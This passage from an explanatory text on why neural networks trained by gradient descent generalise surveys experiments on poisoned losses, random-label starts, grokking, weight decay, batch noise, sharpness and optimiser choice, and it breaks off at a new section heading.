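Random sampling can show what a typical solution that fits the training data is like, but only for small training sets. With full-scale training sets, researchers can instead look for gradient training runs that fit correctly labelled data but still do badly on new examples. The random-label experiment did not show whether such runs exist. They do, although researchers sometimes had to interfere a good deal with training to produce them.

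### Solutions built to fail

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, interfered the most. They trained networks on a "poisoned" loss, which rewards right answers on the training set and wrong answers on a second set of examples from the same source:

poisoned loss = (1 − β) × training loss + β × average of −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of a poison example, so the second term is small when p is close to zero. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch. A large enough network can bring both terms to zero, and it then fits the training set but fails on new data.

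Huang and colleagues first tried this on the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They saved the weights after every tenth epoch of an ordinary SGD run and started poisoned training from each saved point. Each time, poisoned training found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5%. They then trained ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ordinary training reached 97.1% test accuracy and poisoned training reached 28.2%. Both runs started from the same initial weights and reached 100% training accuracy.

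The poison term pushed the weights to bad solutions, so these runs show only that such solutions exist, even close to the path of an ordinary run. Without that term, SGD did not reach any of them.

Huang and colleagues think gradient descent missed the bad solutions because their basins are so small. They defined a solution's basin as the surrounding region where the loss stays below 0.1, and estimated its volume by measuring how far it extends in 3,000 random directions. On SVHN, the good basins had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin needs to be only 9% wider in every direction to have about 10¹⁰¹⁰⁰ times the volume.

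*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extends the experiment to subsets of MNIST (6,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (5,000 images). Poisoned solutions again had much less volume, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with little poison. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to reduce the volume noticeably. The paper concludes that the volume hypothesis could plausibly explain why such solutions do not turn up in practice.

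However, these measurements compare individual basins, while the volume hypothesis is about their total volume. Many small basins could add up to a large volume. Solutions that fit extra wrong labels may also be much rarer than other solutions that generalise badly. Peleg and Hein measured the total by random sampling and found that typical networks that fit the training data were much less accurate than networks trained with SGD, though they used only 16 training images.

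Huang and colleagues also built a problem on which ordinary SGD fails without any poisoned data. Red and blue points lie on rings around a common centre. When the gap between the inner red and blue rings is wide, networks learn a circular boundary. When the gap is narrow, SGD picks out individual red points and keeps its boundary away from the more numerous blue ones. A circle would separate the classes correctly, but it would pass very close to the points on both rings. The bias towards a wide margin, which helps on many problems, leads to the wrong solution here.

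### Starting from random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, kept the usual loss and the correct labels, and changed only the starting weights. Their procedure was:

1. Make several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and give each copy a random label.
2. Train the network on these copies with plain SGD, from an ordinary random start, until it fits them all.
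3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their correct labels.

The first two steps use no correct labels, so the bad starting point contains no information about which answers to get wrong. Liu and colleagues tried the method with four architectures and four image datasets. The table gives ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row.

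| Additions to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
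| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

In the first row, both runs use the same architecture, training images, labels, loss and algorithm, and both networks fit the training images perfectly, so the 28.8-point drop comes only from the starting weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the drop was as large as 40 points.

Data augmentation (here, random crops and flips of the images) and weight decay each removed most of the gap, and together they almost closed it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had thought.

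The momentum row shows that explicit regularisation, though enough to undo this bad start, isn't necessary. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. It is part of the optimiser and adds no penalty or new examples, yet on its own it raised accuracy from the bad start to 89.0%, almost the same as from a random start. It may help by making the steps larger. With the setting of 0.9 that Liu and colleagues used, each gradient eventually has ten times the effect it would have in plain SGD. They mention that a very large learning rate for a few steps might also free SGD from a bad start, and they kept to standard schedules to avoid this.

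When plain SGD trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from a random start, the weights moved 0.95 times the length of the final weight vector. From the bad start they moved only 0.21 times the final vector's length, which suggests that SGD changed the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels. With all three additions, they moved 12.4 times the final vector's length from the bad start.

The distance of 12.4 times the length of the final weights overstates how much the network's behaviour changed. The starting weights must have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so much of the movement was shrinkage. ResNets contain normalisation layers, which cancel the effect of shrinking most of the weights. The distance of 0.21 is easier to interpret, because the network stayed close to its starting weights and still did badly on the test set.

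Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that training on random labels can speed up later training, even after allowing for the size of the weights, because the weights align with the main directions in which the images vary. However, they used different images for the later training, so the network did not need to replace the labels it had memorised. They also report that later layers can become too specialised to the random labels, which may hide the benefit.

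The initial weights also matter when all the training labels are random. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that start from different weights and perfectly memorise the same random labels still make substantially different predictions on unseen images.

### How weight decay removes a bad start

The linear model with two weights shows why weight decay helps. Its training example is the input (1, 2) with the target 5, and gradient descent without weight decay never changes the component of the starting weights along (2, −1). Weight decay adds the penalty ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, so each step also multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks that component towards zero. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.999.

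Suppose the true weights are (1, 2) and training starts from (20, −10), which lies entirely in the direction the training example does not cover. In ten steps, the error on that example falls from 5 to about 0.015. The weights are then roughly (20.8, −7.9), so the model's output for the input (1, 0) is 20.8 instead of 1. Weight decay removes a thousandth of the unwanted component at each step, so the output comes within 0.1 of the correct answer only after about 5,300 steps. Without weight decay, it would stay at 21.

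This model fits its training data quickly but takes about 500 times as long to generalise. Researchers call this kind of delay in neural networks grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes as well.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues were the first to describe the delay, in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn from the equations how the numbers relate.

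In the best-known run, the network was trained on half the table. It reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect on the rest of the table only after about a million.

This run started from ordinary random weights, with correct labels and the usual loss. If Power and colleagues had stopped it after 10,000 steps, gradient descent would have produced a network that fitted its training equations and was useless on the others. With larger training sets, test accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within their step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

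In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and worked out what it computed. The network soon fitted the training sums, but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

The final network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It represents a number a as the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, combines the angles for a and b with trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer c by

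cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. A single value of k does not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network added up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's outputs, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly.

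Once they knew the frequencies, they could go back and measure how much the network relied on them during training:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation mechanism grew and took over more of the work on the training sums, while the loss on the test sums stayed high. The sum of the squared weights fell.
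- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorising part faded, the squared weights fell sharply and the network began to generalise.

The late jump in test accuracy is therefore the end of a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute this change to weight decay, because their networks did not grok without it or some other regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the network first memorises the training data, and then weight decay removes noise and refines the frequencies over two further stages.

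The memorising and generalising networks have almost the same training loss, but the generalising one has smaller weights. Once the training loss is close to zero, the weight decay penalty makes up most of what is left to reduce. Gradient descent reaches the generalising solution here because of this explicit penalty.

Weight decay isn't always necessary, because the best-known run of Power and colleagues generalised without it, using Adam. That run used smaller batches and lasted a million steps, compared with 40,000 full-batch steps in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, and either difference might matter. In other runs, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the training data needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

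### Why the amount of data matters

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay favours the generalising mechanism, and predict when it will not. They call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and call it efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. As with linear classifiers, larger outputs lower the loss even after a perfect fit, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore shifts the network towards the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is the more efficient one but takes longer to learn.

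To produce outputs of a given size, a network that memorises needs more squared weight as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example. A general rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising takes 0.2 units of squared weight per example and the general rule takes 400 units in total. The rule then needs less squared weight than memorising once there are more than 2,000 examples. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both solutions in the same proportion, so the critical training set size stays at 2,000.

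Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on addition modulo 113.

- To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels. The weights needed for a given output grew with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the general rule, they did not, although they varied considerably between seeds.
- They trained a network on the whole table and then continued on a small part of it. Below a critical size, its accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. They call this ungrokking.
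- Close to the critical size, they expected that some networks might end with a mixture of both circuits. At least six of 200 runs clearly did, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support, because the theory permitted this outcome without requiring it.

Ungrokking is the most striking of these results. The network started with the right answer to every sum, so it already fitted the smaller, correctly labelled training set. Further training on that set still replaced its general rule with memorised answers. Weight decay therefore favours small weights whether or not the solution generalises, just as the small-norm bias in linear models helps with some target functions and not others.

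The main weakness of this account is that it relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. Their experiments do not test this suggestion. It is plausible, though, because gradient descent on linear classifiers also approaches the maximum margin very slowly.

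### The size of the weights, and ways around it

The size of the starting weights also affects the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules by starting from very large weights, and eliminated it on arithmetic by controlling the size of the weights. The explanation resembles the linear example, in that a network with large weights can memorise quickly, but regularisation then takes a long time to shrink the weights. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports one run on addition modulo 17 with starting weights five times the standard size. The network fitted the training sums after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500.

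The learning rate and the strength of weight decay can also determine where a run ends. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, all with full-batch gradient descent and the same 368 training sums. It gives one example of each outcome:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | Fits the training data but does not generalise |
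| 2.36 | 0.00012 | Fits the training data and generalises |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | Fits the training data, then loses the fit |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | Never fits the training data |

The first of these runs might have generalised eventually. In the linear model, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay determines how fast a bad start fades. That product is about ten times smaller in the first row than in the second, where the network took 8,300 steps to reach 90% test accuracy.

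*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measures the delay between memorisation and generalisation in small networks trained on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the training data made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made only a 1.2-fold difference. A formula fitted to the results, which also includes the learning rate and weight decay, explains about 73% of the variation.

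In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) found that almost no transformers generalised when weight decay was below about 0.016. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2, the time to generalise fell from 1,090 epochs to 83, and at 10 the networks collapsed. Kataria instead found a sharp boundary at a weight decay of around 1, so the threshold apparently depends on the set-up.

Generalising does not seem to require small weights. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, whose molecules then take a very long time to settle. In its molecular-dynamics simulation on addition modulo 67, low-loss solutions were not scarce between the memorising and generalising ones. The paper therefore attributes the delay in generalising to the tiny gradients that remain once a network has fitted its training data.

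To test this, the researchers built an optimiser called WanD, which combines the gradient of the training loss with random motion and a push away from loss values it has already visited. WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, much like AdamW, but it used no weight decay and had almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The norm of its weights rose to about 175, although earlier experiments had avoided grokking by holding the norm at 30. This is good evidence that grokking isn't only a matter of shrinking the weights. So far, WanD has worked only on arithmetic tasks, and it becomes unstable close to generalising.

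In the same simulation, typical low-loss networks did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y, the operation that Power and colleagues' networks never learned. Even an optimiser that sampled evenly from the solutions that fit the training data would therefore fail on it.

Researchers still disagree about what keeps a network at a memorising solution. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that the entropy measurements show that good solutions are accessible, but not how training moves between solutions. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* finds energy barriers in linear networks trained with a penalty on the squared weights, and argues that these barriers trap the network. This result and the glass study's could both be right, since the glass study examined transformers and counted only the training loss as energy, without any penalty.

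### What this means for gradient descent "by itself"

If "by itself" means from an ordinary random start and without explicit regularisation, whether gradient descent produces good generalisation depends on the task. Under these conditions, ResNet18 reached 84.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which fell to 56.0% when Liu and colleagues used a start that nobody would choose in practice. Their result shows that the ordinary start contributes to good generalisation, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary image training to generalise so badly. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, a network with an ordinary start generalised only with regularisation.

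Regularisation is not a complete explanation either. Momentum overcame the bad start on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, and WanD learned modular addition without it. Whether a given start and penalty lead to a good solution also depends on the training data. In the ungrokking experiments, training with weight decay after too many correct examples had been removed turned a network that generalised perfectly into one that memorised.

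## Experiments that vary the noise and the optimiser

SGD computes each step from a small batch of training examples, so the step differs a little from the one the whole training set would give. Researchers call this random difference SGD noise, and according to an influential account, it is a major reason for good generalisation. Researchers have tested this account by removing the noise, measuring the solutions that noisy training finds, and changing the optimiser.

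### Noise and narrow minima

The account depends on the shape of the loss around a minimum, a weight setting that no small change improves. The loss rises slowly as the weights move away from a flat minimum and steeply as they move away from a sharp one. Suppose moving one weight a distance d from a minimum raises the loss by ½hd², where h is the curvature. If noise moves the weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 when h is 1, but by 0.5 when h is 100. Noise is therefore more likely to push the network out of a sharp minimum than a flat one, so SGD should tend to settle in flat minima.

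People commonly give two reasons for expecting flat minima to generalise well. First, we can write down the weights at a flat minimum with less precision, so the solution has a shorter description. Second, the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, tested the account by making the batches larger, which reduces the noise. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They used Adam both times and continued until the loss stopped improving. To compare the solutions, they defined

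sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

where "nearby" allows each weight w to change by at most ε(|w| + 1). The table uses ε = 0.001. TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
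| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch solutions fitted the training data about as well as the small-batch ones, but they were sharper and less accurate on new examples. Small batches also moved the weights 3 to 10 times further from their starting point than large batches did. In another experiment, Keskar and colleagues trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved it after each epoch, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. These runs reached flat, accurate solutions only if the small-batch phase had lasted long enough, as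 we would expect if noise helps the network find a good basin.

The results are weaker evidence that flatness causes good generalisation. With large batches, the deep CIFAR-10 network's minimum was about 100 times sharper and its accuracy 2 points lower, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network's minimum was only 9 times sharper but its accuracy 3 points lower. When Keskar and colleagues added data augmentation, the accuracy gap on the deep CIFAR-10 network closed even though the large-batch minimum was still sharp. The network reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones, and the large-batch solution had a sharpness of 469.

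Larger batches also reduce the number of steps per epoch. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 196 steps with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) showed that more steps and better-chosen settings can reduce the harm done by moderately large batches.

### One function, many sharpness values

Sharpness is hard to define because different weights can give exactly the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to make a minimum as sharp as they like without affecting generalisation.

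A network with two weights shows how. It multiplies its input by a positive weight u, passes the result through a ReLU unit and multiplies the output by v. If we multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10, the output stays the same for every input. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Then every pair with uv = 1 fits the example, and all these pairs compute the same function. Their sharpness, by Keskar and colleagues' formula with ε = 0.001, is very different:

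| u | v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0073 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. The pairs with uv = 1 form an infinitely long curve, and the band of nearly fitting pairs around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is surrounded by a low-loss region of infinite volume, so they are all equally flat by this measure. Huang and colleagues measured finite basin volumes only because they left out points that can't be reached from the solution in a straight line within that region.

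Adaptive sharpness, a later measure, avoids the difficulty by letting each weight change by a fixed percentage. If u and v can each change by 1%, their product can rise to at most 1.01² in every row of the table, so all three solutions are equally sharp.

### Full-batch training

The most direct test of SGD noise is to train without it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues did this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient from all 50,000 training images. At first, this did much worse than SGD. They then changed the training procedure in stages. All the runs in the table used weight decay and data augmentation.

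| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25. This reduces the sudden jumps in loss that large steps cause, but does not eliminate them. With clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its accuracy was still 1.9 points lower. So about 18 points of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation, and the rest was a difference between solutions that fitted the training data about equally well.

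The gradient penalty removed that remainder. It comes from earlier theoretical work, which found that SGD with steps of ordinary size behaves roughly as though it were minimising

training loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the full-batch gradient is zero, but the average of the squared batch gradients is 9. SGD therefore tends to avoid settings of the weights where the batch gradients differ, while full-batch descent does not unless we add a penalty on that average. At a perfect fit, where every example's gradient is zero, the penalty is also zero, so it can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path taken to get there.

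Other runs suggest that randomness itself contributes little. SGD reached 95.25% with the same small batches in the same order every epoch, and Geiping and colleagues attribute even this small drop to the network's normalisation layers. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient gave 61.4% or 79.3%, depending on the type of noise. Adding the gradient penalty to SGD hardly changed accuracy, as we would expect if SGD already has the penalty's effect.

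Random crops and flips are another source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues also replaced them with ten fixed altered copies of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. With no altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, and SGD with retuned settings reached 90.07%.

These experiments show that good generalisation on CIFAR-10 doesn't require SGD noise. The best full-batch runs used two explicit penalties, one on the weights and one on the gradients, so the results don't show that gradient descent matches SGD by itself. Flatness may also still matter, since clipping and the gradient penalty both led to flatter minima.

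### Does flatness predict generalisation?

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and newer networks. They ranked the networks by sharpness and by test error, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). If flat minima generalise better, the correlation should be clearly positive.

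The correlation was close to zero or negative for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. It never exceeded 0.04 for 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the seed used in their last stage of training.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10, where earlier studies had found a strong link between flatness and generalisation. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers, and kept only networks with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter minima did generalise better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the networks' outputs. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68.

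Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima, so flatness appears to help whenever a higher learning rate does. This could explain why earlier studies, which often varied the learning rate or batch size, found a positive link between flatness and generalisation.

The best definition of sharpness also depends on the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a linear model in which each weight is a product of two numbers, with uncorrelated inputs of equal size. One form of adaptive sharpness, which averages over random changes, equals the sum of the absolute weights. Another, which considers the worst change, equals the largest absolute weight. For the weights (0, 2.5), the sum and the maximum are both 2.5, and for (1, 2) they are 3 and 2. So (0, 2.5) is the flatter solution by the averaged measure but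 the sharper one by the worst-case measure. The averaged measure suits problems with sparse true weights, and the worst-case measure suits those whose true weights are spread evenly.

In some simple networks, even the flattest minima can generalise badly. A weak correlation does not show this, because it could simply mean that some sharp minima generalise well, as Dinh and colleagues had shown. Wen, Li and Ma prove it in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each −1 or 1, and the correct label is the product of the first two.

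In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that shift each unit's threshold), every one of the flattest solutions that fit the training data provably generalises well, given enough examples. With bias terms in the first layer, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Such a network can assign one hidden unit to each training input and set the unit's threshold so that it responds only to that input. The network then gives the right answer on the training set and outputs zero everywhere else. With 100 training examples and inputs of 30 binary coordinates, it gets all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs wrong.

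This memorising network is as flat as any solution that fits the training examples can be. With squared error, the sharpness of an exact fit depends only on how strongly the network's outputs on the training examples respond to changes in the weights. This response has a lower limit, which the memorising network reaches. A network with four active units that computes the correct rule reaches the same limit, so fit to the training examples and sharpness together do not distinguish the two networks.

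Wen and colleagues also trained such networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which changes each gradient step to lower the highest loss in a small region around the weights.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias | yes | yes |
| With bias | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

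In the second row, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution did much worse on new inputs. In the last row, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though equally flat memorising solutions existed. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to the solution that generalised, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it was.

### More data makes basins smaller

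Flatness also wrongly predicts which networks generalise better when we compare training sets of different sizes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the 2025 paper that extended the poisoned-data experiments, compared networks trained on 60 MNIST images with networks trained on all 60,000. Both groups fit the 60 images, so we can compare their basins using the loss on those images alone. The networks trained on 60 images had much larger basins but a test accuracy of only about 68%, compared with 98% for the others.

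As the training set grew, almost every basin shrank, because changes to the weights that had been harmless began to cause errors on the new images. The solutions with large basins on small training sets soon stopped fitting the data at all. This left the better solutions, whose basins had been relatively small, with the largest ones. At every training-set size tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training found a solution with a larger basin than those of the solutions found with more data. This fits the view that gradient descent tends to find large basins, and helps to explain why training on little data doesn't find the solutions that more data would give.

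For a fully connected network on MNIST, the basins shrank as the number of training images, D, grew. The greatest distance the weights could move before the loss crossed the threshold was proportional to D^(−0.18), so ten times as many images shorten it by about a third. This reduction multiplies across every weight, so in a network with 10,000 weights the basin's volume would fall by a factor of about 10¹⁸⁰⁰.

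The older account held up better when the training set was fixed. Training with small batches or SAM led to larger basins and somewhat better accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples also shrank the basins more than adding the same number of correct ones, which suggests that most sharp minima are bad and that seeking them out would be a poor strategy. In modular arithmetic, however, the basin shrank steadily as the network moved from memorising to generalising, while its training loss hardly changed. The network had learned a simple algorithm, but one that needed precise weights.

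### Seeing each example once

All these experiments repeat the training examples many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so the question is different for them. A batch that the network hasn't yet trained on is in effect a test set. The network's average loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on the source of the data, and the gradient of the batch loss estimates the gradient of that expected loss. The network can't lower its loss on later batches just by memorising earlier ones.

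In this setting, good generalisation to the same distribution needs no separate explanation once the training loss is low. We still have to explain why gradient descent reaches a low loss, and which of the networks with that loss it reaches. The choice among them matters mainly under new conditions, because networks with equal expected loss can behave very differently on inputs that the source seldom or never produces. If one example in ten million is of a certain kind, an extra loss of 5 on every such example raises the average loss by only 0.0000005.

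Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the effect of SGD noise in repeated and single-pass training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and the language model GPT-2-small on C4, a collection of web text. They also trained a convolutional network on ImageNet for ten epochs, with data augmentation to approximate a single pass.

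When the networks saw the same examples repeatedly, runs with large batches improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than runs with small batches. This agrees with the older account that noise from small batches helps generalisation. In single-pass training, that advantage disappeared, and larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. Small batches still have a practical benefit, since each step takes less computation, but they did not lead to better solutions.

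Vyas and colleagues tested whether less noisy runs did better because they were moving towards different, better solutions. They switched some runs from small to large batches partway through to reduce the noise. The loss dropped quickly and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. Switching from large to small batches had the opposite effect. They also found that the networks computed similar functions once the noise was equal. They conclude that noisy runs follow roughly the path of noiseless gradient descent, which they call the "golden path".

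A version of the golden path hypothesis has been proved for a quadratic loss, where noise leaves the average path unchanged and only adds scatter around it. For real networks, which have more complicated losses, it remains a hypothesis supported by experiments on fairly small models. Networks with similar outputs overall can still disagree on rare inputs, so the result gives little evidence about behaviour under new conditions.

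Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, can still improve results in a single pass, even though there is no gap between training and test loss for it to close. When developers fine-tune a model, they train it further on a smaller dataset and often repeat the examples, so the findings on repeated training may still apply.

### Different optimisers at equal loss

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they find. They propose designing optimisers to produce solutions with chosen properties, much as engineers already do with architectures.

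The optimiser can matter even without noise, as the linear model with two weights shows. Its training example is again the input (1, 2) with the target 5, and gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2). Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so this division makes the two steps equal, and Adam moves in the direction (1, 1) to about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but for the input (1, 0) the gradient descent solution gives 1 and the Adam solution gives about 1.67.

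Muon, a newer optimiser, applies a similar idea to whole weight matrices by making the singular values of each step nearly equal. In matrix factorisation, gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions because small singular values grow slowly. Muon should weaken that tendency.

The choice of optimiser sometimes makes very little difference to test accuracy. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, a fully connected network trained on all of MNIST scored 97.7% with AdamW, 97.9% with SGD and 97.8% with SAM. With only 60 training images, the three scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

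Evolution strategies, which researchers have used to fine-tune language models, differ more from gradient descent. At each step, they make many copies of the network, add random noise to the weights of each, and move the original weights towards the copies that scored best. On average, the basic method follows the gradient of the loss averaged over the noisy copies. When the noise has a small standard deviation σ, that average is approximately

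training loss + ½σ² × sum of the curvatures for all the weights

The second term penalises sharpness, which is consistent with the claim by Zhang, Li and colleagues that a family of gradient-free methods tends towards flat minima.

Such a penalty can change what a model learns. Suppose we write each weight of the linear model as a product, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, and start all four numbers at the same small value. Gradient descent ends near (w₁, w₂) = (0, 2.5), as it did with squared weights. The sum of the curvatures is 20 there, but 10 at the flattest fitting solution, (5, 0). An evolution strategy with little noise and enough copies would eventually move to a point near (5, 0). For the input (1, 0), the model would output about 5 after training with the evolution strategy and about 0 after gradient descent. We can't tell which answer is better without knowing the true weights.

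This calculation gives a reason to expect evolution strategies to generalise differently, but we can't use it to estimate how large the difference is in a language model. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well and often changes them only slightly, so a weak preference for flat solutions may have little time to affect the result.

The optimiser's settings appear to affect how well fine-tuned image models handle unfamiliar images. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained on a much larger set of images than ImageNet. Other researchers had fine-tuned nearly all of these versions on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Higher learning rates were associated with more errors on sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs, but not on ordinary ImageNet test images. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that a low learning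 rate preserves more of what CLIP had learned before fine-tuning. The versions at flatter minima were also consistently worse on the unfamiliar images, the opposite of what the older account predicts.

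## Repeated training runs that agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere

The simplest controlled comparison changes only the random seed. Researchers train many copies of a network with the same data, architecture, optimiser and settings, then compare how much their scores vary on an ordinary test set and under new conditions. If the scores vary much more under new conditions, this shows that the training setup did not determine how the network behaves there.

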